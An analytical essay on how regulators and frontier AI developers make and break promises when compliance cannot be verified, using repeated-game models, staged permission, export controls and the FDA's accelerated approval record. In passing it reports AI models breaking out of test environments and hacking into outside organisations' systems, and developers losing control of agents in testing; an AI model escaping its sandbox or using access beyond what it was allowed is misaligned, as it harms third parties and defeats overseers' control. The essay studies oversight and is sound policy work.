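# Promises between regulators and frontier AI developers when compliance cannot be fully verified

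## What is the bargain, and how can either side break it?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A regulator here means any public body that can grant, limit or withdraw a developer's permission to train, release or export a model, or to use computing power. In the bargain between them, the developer gets permission and in return promises safeguards, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or watching for misuse afterwards. A condition is anything the developer must do to get or keep the permission.

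Neither side can fully check whether the other is keeping its promises, and the two sides act on them at different times. A developer can release a model today and let the monitoring lapse next month, and a regulator can clear a release in spring and cancel it in summer. The same problem arises between firms, where much of what matters never gets into an enforceable contract. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) study relational contracts, which are informal agreements that hold only while both sides expect enough from future dealings.

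Few bargains between regulators and AI developers look like a formal licence. In the United States, developers have mostly been able to release models because nobody forbids it. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. At the federal level, six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

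### What each side wants and knows

The developer wants to release early and to spend little on safeguards that its customers do not pay for. It also wants lasting permission, because it invests in a model long before the model earns anything. The regulator wants to avoid a catastrophe, but it also wants the industry. Refusing every release would guard against catastrophe but would be very expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion for 2026, and according to budget projections, that money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

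The developer knows which tests it ran, how they came out and what a safeguard really costs, and the regulator mostly doesn't. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. SB 53 therefore leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the claims. The regulator also faces what *Trust but Verify* calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed.

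The developer lacks information too. It cannot see what intelligence the government holds about its model, and it does not know what next year's officials will accept as an adequate safeguard.

### Four degrees of visibility

Conduct is observable if the other party can see it, perhaps with error. It is verifiable if someone can prove it to a court or another third party with the power to enforce the promise. Baker and colleagues build their theory on this distinction, since a formal contract needs terms that an outsider can verify, while a relational contract can rest on what only the parties observe.

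Few duties are easier to verify than a duty to publish. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a frontier developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model, including such items as the release date and the intended uses. A judge can check this by visiting the website. A current dispute is also about what a developer published. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the safety reports for three later releases. The group alleges three violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI says it is confident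 that it complies, and it did assess the models under an older framework. A court would have to decide whether the omission breaks the law, but anyone can see from the reports that the tiers are missing.

Other conduct is obvious to both parties but hard to prove to anyone else. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department, often before release and often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings. Suppose an evaluator finds during classified testing that a promised fix does not work. The developer may know this, and know that the government knows it, but neither could easily present the result in open court. The agreements are voluntary in any case, but the government can take the failure into account in later dealings with the developer.

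A regulator sees some conduct only through signals, meaning evidence, such as an audit result or an incident, that is more likely under one kind of conduct than another. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company had chosen to test. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. A break-out is surely more likely at a company that skimped on isolation, but a careful company can suffer one too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta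 also got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. That helps OpenAI only if the other companies had kept their safeguards, because if they had all skimped, the shared record counts against all of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

The regulator doesn't see some conduct at all, because a developer can run a model inside the company before any outsider touches it. California's SB 53 provides for large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use, and it exempts those assessments from public-records requests. The state therefore relies on the company's description of events that no official witnessed. The November lawsuit also relies on a company's account. Its figure of more than 80 occasions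 on which OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing comes from OpenAI itself, IBTimes UK reports, and Bonta complains that the true extent of the violations is unknown.

### Reneging, and what resembles it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is either impossible or costly. Reneging means breaking such a promise because doing so has become more profitable than keeping it. The definition includes the motive because a promised safeguard can be missing for other reasons.

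A developer can also break its promise through an honest failure. Anthropic ran security evaluations with an outside partner and told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three models used the connection to enter the real systems of three organisations. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the earliest cases date from April 2026 and that Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own transcripts. It is hard to see what Anthropic could have gained from this. Still, honest failures are not fully separate from deliberate ones, because checking a configuration takes time and a company that does less of it will have more accidents, even if each is honest when taken alone. In its case against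 OpenAI, California in effect argues that the accident resulted from an earlier choice.

The parties may also disagree about what was promised. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch the company was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI answered that these applied only to a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also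 had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, distinguish a promise's credibility (whether others will believe it) from its clarity (whether they will understand it). The two problems are entangled between regulators and AI developers. When one side does something unexpected, the other has to guess whether the cause is a misunderstanding or gaming. SB 53 makes this harder because the company that writes the framework is also the first to interpret it and has some reason to prefer vague wording.

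Neither side breaks the bargain when both agree to revise it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the US government from 2024, and both renegotiated them in 2026 to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

### One round of the game

A simple game shows why the bargain is fragile even when its terms are clear. The regulator chooses whether to grant permission, and the developer chooses whether to keep a costly safeguard. The payoffs are illustrative.

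| | Developer keeps the safeguard | Developer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator permits** | developer 6, regulator 5 | developer 10, regulator −5 |
| **Regulator withholds** | both 0 | both 0 |

Economists call a single round like this the stage game. If the regulator grants permission, the developer earns 6 by keeping the safeguard and 10 by skipping it. The difference of 4 is called the temptation, the immediate gain from breaking the promise. A developer that cares only about this round will skip the safeguard. The regulator can predict this, so it withholds permission and gets 0 instead of −5. The round ends at (0, 0), with the developer's payoff listed first, although both sides would have preferred the (6, 5) they could have reached if the regulator had granted permission and the developer had kept the safeguard.

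The outcome would be the same if the regulator and the developer chose at the same moment. Any real chance of a permission would still make skipping the safeguard the better choice for the developer, so the regulator would still withhold permission. A sincere promise from the developer doesn't help either, unless the regulator has some reason to believe it. With these numbers, the regulator breaks even on granting permission when it thinks there is a one-half chance that the developer will keep the safeguard. The game has the same structure as the economist David Kreps's "trust game", which Gibbons and Henderson use to introduce the subject.

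If the conduct can be verified, a court can enforce the bargain. A fine of more than 4, if it is certain to be imposed, brings the payoff from skipping below 6, so the developer keeps its word even in a single round. In practice the fine has to be large relative to the gain, and $1 million per violation may not be. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that a builder may absorb a low penalty as a cost of doing business, while a high one may drive it away altogether. They model a repeated game in which regulators fine a model builder in proportion to its violation of fairness or privacy limits, which assumes that regulators can measure the violation. That assumption is reasonable for some statistical properties of a finished model, but not for what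 happens inside a company's testing environment.

The table is pessimistic about developers because the regulator cannot see how much a given company cares about the safeguard, and the permission has to work for those that care less. A developer that valued the safeguard for its own sake by more than 4 would keep it without enforcement. Developers do sometimes act voluntarily, it seems. Anthropic announced in late 2026 that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve safety, apparently without an order to do so.

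### Repeating the game

Suppose the same two parties now meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and the regulator sees exactly what the developer did. The regulator grants permission as long as the developer has always kept the safeguard, and withholds permission for good after one breach.

The developer has to compare income today with income later, and for this it needs a discount factor, written δ: the value today of one unit that it will receive next period, a number between 0 and 1. If the developer keeps the safeguard for ever, its income is worth

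6 + 6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ + …

Call this sum V. It consists of 6 now plus the same stream again one period later, so V = 6 + δV, which gives V = 6/(1 − δ). If the developer skips, it gets 10 once and then nothing. Keeping is at least as good when

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, that is, when 1 − δ ≤ 0.6, or δ ≥ 0.4.

A single comparison is enough because a developer that has kept its word so far faces the same choice each period. The regulator's threat to withhold permission after a breach is also credible, at least in theory. After a breach, the developer has no future permission to lose, so it would skip what it promised if it were given permission again, and the regulator does best by withholding it.

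Gibbons and Henderson reach the same result using an interest rate r. If C is the payoff from cooperating, D from defecting and P from punishment, cooperating is the better choice when r < (C − P)/(D − C). Here that limit is 6/4, or 1.5. At that rate, one unit next period is worth 1/(1 + r) today, or 0.4. In terms of δ, the general condition is δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), so the threshold rises with D. If skipping brought 30 instead of 10, the developer would need a δ of at least 0.8.

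δ measures both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. Suppose money earns 10 per cent a year and the parties have a 90 per cent chance of still dealing with each other next year. Then δ is 0.9/1.1, about 0.82, and the bargain holds easily. If the chance falls to 40 per cent, because the company may fail or a new government may abolish the regulator, δ drops to about 0.36 and the same developer skips. A known final round is worse still. The developer would skip in that round, so the regulator would withhold in it. The round before would then have no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

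No court has to enforce this bargain. The regulator enforces the promise itself by withdrawing the permission, so it only has to observe the breach. As a public body, it is slightly less free to do this than a firm is to drop a supplier, because a developer can sue and make it justify the decision. Perfect observation is also a strong assumption. With noisy signals, permanent withdrawal would sooner or later hit a developer that had kept its promise.

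### How the regulator can renege

In the table, the regulator has no reason to cheat a developer that keeps its safeguard, because the regulator gets 5 for permitting and 0 for withholding. Its temptations to cheat come from factors outside the table, such as elections or public alarm.

A regulator can renege by moving the standard after the developer has met it, or by withdrawing permission without cause. Anthropic alleges something close to both. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic had to disable all access to them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before launch. It also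 says that the government's letter gave no specific reason, and that the only evidence it received was verbal and concerned a narrow way around the safeguards. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

That is one party's account. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) adds that the department acted after Amazon and other companies had warned it about the models, and that it lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks. By this account, the order looks more like a temporary suspension after a bad signal, which is a normal part of such a bargain. Calling it reneging would require knowing what the government had promised, and neither side has pointed to a published standard that the order departed from. Later cases may be no easier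 to judge. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, now report informally to a White House office, so a developer may also wonder whether a verdict is based on the tests.

A harsher example involves a government body acting as a customer. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. This penalized the developer for keeping a safeguard, which is the opposite of what the bargain needs.

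The regulator can also break the bargain by failing to punish, which is harder to spot because it looks like patience. When the Midas Project made its complaint in February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There are good legal reasons for that answer, but it leaves developers unable to tell a slow regulator from one that has let the matter drop. In the game, if the regulator relents after a single period without permission, the developer compares 10 followed by 0 with 6 followed by 6. It keeps its promise only if 6 + 6δ ≥ 10, which requires a δ of at least about 0.67 instead of 0.4. If the regulator never withdraws permission, the developer earns 10 every period by skipping and has no reason to settle for 6, however much it values the future. Yet the regulator is tempted to relent, because after a breach it loses 5 for each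 further period of withdrawal if the developer would now behave. The developer can work this out before it decides whether to skip.

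## How can permission be granted in stages and on conditions?

A regulator can grant limited permission, watch how the developer uses it, and then grant more, instead of granting all or nothing at the outset. A breach at an early stage does less damage, and the prospect of further permission gives the developer a reason to comply. How much leverage the regulator keeps depends largely on what it can take back, which varies considerably among the main instruments.

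| Instrument | What the developer gets | What opens the next stage | What the regulator can withdraw | What it cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Review before release** | a verdict and, if review is mandatory, the right to release | a finished review, or the end of the review period | clearance, until the release | copies that have left the developer's control |
| **Selected users first** | release to named customers | evidence that the safeguards work | access through the developer's own servers | what users have learned, and any leaked copy |
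| **Provisional or time-limited licence** | permission until a set date or a failed condition | renewal on new evidence | the permission itself | income already earned, models already published |
| **Computing power in tranches** | chips or rented capacity up to a limit | compliance with the terms of the last tranche | later deliveries and rented capacity | chips already delivered, models already trained |

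### Review before release

The United States has a review process that doesn't involve formal permission. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for examining new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Under the order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often say it comes before public release, which may happen much later.

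The same text rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release a model even if it does badly in the review. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

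Developers may take part in a federal review partly to attract customers. One software executive told TechTarget that a completed review could become a "trust signal" for corporate buyers. Developers also have reason to stay on good terms with a government that can hurt them in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how actions such as the June suspension of Anthropic's models affect companies' compliance. The headline of Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems right to the extent that developers expect trouble if they refuse, but the licence is unusual because only a small group of people knows its conditions.

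*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the finished framework or when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether they took part, according to CBS News, although OpenAI's chief executive has said that the company submitted its Astra model.

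A condition can only guide developers who know what it is. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out. The framework may therefore still work as a set of conditions for the large companies, but smaller developers have to guess what it requires, and outsiders cannot tell whether a released model passed, failed or never went through the review.

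A bill in Congress would make permission to deploy a model depend on the review. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports a timetable of 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could also deploy it if the government missed its deadline.

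That last provision protects developers from an endless review, but it also means that an overstretched reviewer grants permission by failing to act. This is a realistic worry in Washington, where the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The bill gives the job to the NSA, which is presumably less stretched, but models arrive quickly and a modified model needs a new review.

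### Release to selected users first

A developer can give a limited group access to a model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a worrying ability to find software vulnerabilities on its own. On the day Trump signed the June order, the company extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, TechTarget reports, and said a wider release of such models would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Anthropic chose both the group and the condition for wider release. Under the order, the government may help choose the trusted partners if the developer agrees. This gives the government some influence over who gets early access but none over when the model is released to the public.

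While a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can end access by closing accounts. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that they would act if the security services or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) brought them convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both added that other companies may host a model on infrastructure its maker does not fully control. A regulator that wants to be able to stop a model therefore needs some power over the hosts as well.

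Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, ends this kind of control. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and try to remove its safeguards. The regulator can still punish the company that published it, or refuse its next model, but it cannot recall the copies.

A small release to trusted partners can also show a lot about whether the model is useful but rather little about whether the developer is keeping its promise. These partners are trusted because they are unlikely to misuse the model. If a developer has let its misuse monitoring lapse, a hundred bank security teams could use the model for months without anyone noticing the lapse. To learn more, the regulator would have to send in testers who try to misuse the model as the worst members of the public would.

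### Provisional and time-limited licences

Some licences last until the regulator revokes them, and others lapse unless the regulator renews them. A regulator is tempted to relent after a breach, and under the first kind of licence it can do so by doing nothing. If the licence expires by default, the developer has to provide evidence to get it renewed, because it loses its permission when the regulator does nothing.

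An end date can weaken a developer's incentive to comply before its permission expires. If the developer doubts that good conduct will win renewal, it gives future benefits less weight, which means a lower discount factor δ. The regulator can reduce this effect by publishing the renewal requirements in advance.

Neither the United States nor the European Union gives frontier models licences that expire. The EU's AI Act (2024) lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval and lets the European Commission intervene afterwards. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating the model, and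 asking the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk and the developer offers commitments to deal with it, the Act allows the Commission to make those commitments binding and close the matter. The Commission can then enforce what was a voluntary promise with fines, though it still has to find out whether the developer is keeping it. A recall is much easier to order for a model on the developer's servers than for one whose weights are on thousands of private machines.

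In Britain the government has no such powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, notes that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation to see models before release. The ten gaps it identifies include the lack of a power to stop a deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. These powers would cover every stage from training to public use, and the regulator could use them to create a staged licence. It would have limited power over foreign developers, and most of the leading models come from companies based in the United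 States and China.

Australia's plan is more a set of standing duties than a licence. On 10 November, its government announced that frontier AI companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". There is no draft law yet, and according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement gives neither a start date nor thresholds for deciding which companies it covers.

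California's proposal concentrates on emergencies. A report that the state published on 16 November recommends letting officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, the developer could ask a court to block it, and officials would have to lift it when the immediate danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is a useful requirement given what the companies told the British MPs. The state legislature has not yet passed any of these proposals.

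The White House accord sets dates, but they are not stages in this sense because a company gains no new permission by meeting them. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates do make it easier to see who is late.

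### Computing power in tranches

A government can supply computing power in stages, because chips are delivered in shipments and cloud contracts expire. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. In January 2026, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* that it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users, and a third-party laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country. According to the law firm Pillsbury, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to American users.

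These conditions divide a large sale into smaller ones, and BIS can refuse to license the next one. But the laboratory only confirms that the chips match the application. BIS has to rely mostly on the buyer's own screening and records to learn what the buyer did with the last batch.

BIS has had the least leverage over chips already delivered. When BIS (2026) issued guidance in May on which transactions need a licence, it let bona fide data centres keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had also been renting time on them in other countries, and BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls. It tried to regain some leverage with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026.

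An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The foreign companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule sets no safety conditions for American frontier developers, although it can bind American companies that run data centres for those foreign companies.

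The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts serving such customers with chips it already has, it needs a new authorisation, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS decides each application on its merits. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), so data centres may have to apply before they know whether the terms will change.

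BIS cannot see inside most of these data centres, so it shifts the burden of proof to their suppliers. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers come from the listed countries. If the operator cannot or will not answer adequately, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An operator with something to hide therefore gains little by refusing to answer. A regulator could similarly treat a frontier developer that refuses an inspection as having failed it.

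It is less clear how far the government can enforce the rule against chips it has already allowed to be exported. The Vanguard USA reports that an operator that fails to get a licence in time faces future export restrictions. Much of the threat therefore applies to future shipments, which matter more to an operator that plans to expand than to one that has all the chips it needs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because BIS had earlier supported a bill to provide that authority and Congress has not passed it.

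### Starting small

The economist Joel Watson explained why partners might begin with low stakes in two papers, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his model, neither partner knows whether the other has a lasting interest in cooperating, and the stakes can grow over time. Partners who do have that interest can begin cooperating even if they are very suspicious of each other, as long as the initial stakes are low enough. A partner who means to cheat does so early, when it does the other side little harm.

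In the running example, suppose that permission has a scale s, from 0 for none to 1 for full release, and that all the illustrative payoffs are multiplied by s. The developer earns 6s by keeping the safeguard and 10s by skipping it, while the regulator gets 5s in the first case and −5s in the second. We also assume that the regulator always sees a breach and then ends access permanently.

Suppose there are two types of developer and the regulator cannot tell them apart. A patient developer has a δ of 0.8, well above the 0.4 needed to keep its word when permission stays the same. An impatient one has a δ of 0.3, perhaps because it is running out of money, and will eventually cheat. The regulator wants that developer to cheat while s is small.

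If the impatient developer skips the safeguard at the first stage, it earns 10s₁ and loses access. If it behaves at first and cheats at the second stage, it earns 6s₁ now and 10s₂ next period, which is worth 10δs₂ today. It reveals itself early only if

10s₁ > 6s₁ + δ(10s₂), that is, if s₂/s₁ < 0.4/δ.

With a δ of 0.3, the limit is 1.33. If the regulator raises the scale by less than a third at each stage, the impatient developer always does better by cheating now than by waiting, so it cheats at the start.

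Suppose instead that the regulator starts with a small trial at s = 0.1 and then goes straight to full release. Cheating in the trial brings the impatient developer 1, while behaving in the trial and cheating after full release brings 0.6 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.6. Because the final stage is so large, the developer does better by waiting to cheat. It passes the trial exactly as a patient developer would, and the regulator learns nothing until it loses 5.

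Even a schedule that looks gradual can be too steep. Suppose the regulator doubles the scale at each stage, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and then raises it to 1. The impatient developer keeps its promise for the first three stages but breaks it at 0.8, because the rise to 1 is too small to be worth waiting for. The regulator loses 4 in that round, compared with 0.5 if the developer had cheated at the start.

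Slow staging can make a bargain possible where full permission would be too risky. For example, a regulator with a discount factor of 0.7 might see only a 20 per cent chance that the developer is patient. Full permission from the start would give it 5 in every period with a patient developer, a present value of about 16.7, and a loss of 5 with an impatient one. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 × 16.7 − 0.8 × 5, or about −0.7, so it would refuse. If it instead starts at a tenth of full scale and raises the scale by 30 per cent a period, reaching full permission at the tenth stage, the present value with a patient developer falls to about 3.9, but the loss with an impatient one falls to 0.5. The expected payoff is then about 0.4, so the regulator can go ahead.

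The drawback of staging is that the regulator gets only partial use for nine periods from a developer that would have behaved anyway. If the regulator thought the developer was as likely to be patient as not, full permission would be worth about 5.8 to it and the slow schedule only 1.7. On these numbers, staging beats immediate full release only when the regulator puts the chance of a patient developer below about 26 per cent. If the harm to the regulator from a breach at full scale were 50 instead of 5, that cut-off would rise to about 78 per cent. This favours staging for frontier models, because the harms people worry about are very large, though a large enough harm would also justify refusing permission altogether.

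Developers just short of the 0.4 threshold take the longest to screen. At a δ of 0.36, the regulator can raise the scale by only about 11 per cent at a time, so getting from 0.1 to 1 takes more than 20 steps. A new frontier model may be obsolete by then. The regulator could instead spread the stages over successive models, basing the initial scale of each release on the developer's record with the previous model.

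Staging permission by scale assumes that the regulator and the developer mean the same thing by scale. A release to ten per cent of users may carry more than ten per cent of the danger, because a single capable attacker is enough to cause some harms. A small release may therefore give the regulator less protection than the share of users suggests.

### The last stage

Suppose the final stage is one the regulator cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights, and the developer has promised to maintain a safeguard afterwards, perhaps by watching for misuse and sending out fixes. Once the weights are out, the developer has no permission for that model left to lose, so it does better by skipping the safeguard, however patient it is. If the income continues, the same holds in every later period. This is the problem of the known last round again. The regulator should therefore refuse the final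 stage, which gives the developer less reason to behave in the earlier stages.

An irreversible stage is easier to justify when the safety case rests on safeguards already built into the model than when it rests on what the developer will do later. For example, if the developer promised to keep dangerous material out of the training data, the regulator can test for this before publication, and the developer has no remaining commitment to break.

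The regulator can also use the next model as leverage. Suppose that a developer which neglects its published model gains 4 in every period but loses permission for a successor that would have earned it 6 a period, starting next period. It keeps its promise only if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 0.67.

This test is harder to meet than the original 0.4 because the regulator cannot stop the income from the published model. The threat does not work at all on a company with no successor model planned. Even when it works on the developer, it does not affect copies that other people have already changed.

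### How accelerated drug approval worked out

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve some drugs before the evidence is complete. It can grant this "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company may start selling the drug at once, but it promises to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients actually do better. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or never takes place.

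The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the programme in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA had granted, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of these were more than five years late, including one that was nearly twelve years late. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

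The 35 make up about an eighth of all the approvals, so most companies had not broken their word in this way. Some companies surely had honest reasons for delay. Patients have little reason to join a trial that may put them in the comparison group when a doctor can prescribe the drug, so the early permission makes the promised evidence harder to collect. But the design also gives companies a reason to be slow. Accelerated approval is provisional, but it lets the company sell to every eligible patient from the first day. In terms of the running example, s is already 1. A successful trial adds little to the permission and a failed one may end it, so a company with doubts about its drug does best by delaying the trial.

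Withdrawal was slow too. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020. Although the FDA had the power to do this all along, the manufacturer contested the proposal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval, and to set enrolment targets and other milestones. Companies must report progress every six months, and a company that fails to pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law. The FDA also has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

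The FDA has used both the new condition for approval and the faster withdrawal procedure. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug. The manufacturer, Regeneron, said the only obstacle was how far enrolment in the confirmatory trials had progressed. A month earlier, the FDA had completed its first withdrawal under the faster procedure, for the myeloma drug Pepaxto, about seven months after proposing it. Makena's withdrawal had taken two and a half years from proposal to completion. Pepaxto was an easier case, though, because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. Two cases are also too few to show whether overdue trials have become rarer.

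Even a completed confirmatory trial may not show whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still open. Only 20 of the 46 had shown longer survival or a better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had therefore given some drugs regular approval based on further surrogate measures. This may be defensible for slow-moving cancers, but it is weaker evidence than accelerated approval originally seemed to promise.

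The drug record suggests that for frontier AI it is better to ask for the evidence, or at least a test already in progress, before granting the stage that earns most of the money. The FDA could stop further sales of Makena, but a regulator that allows a developer to publish a model's weights cannot cut off the supply later.

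## What can a regulator check, and will it keep checking?

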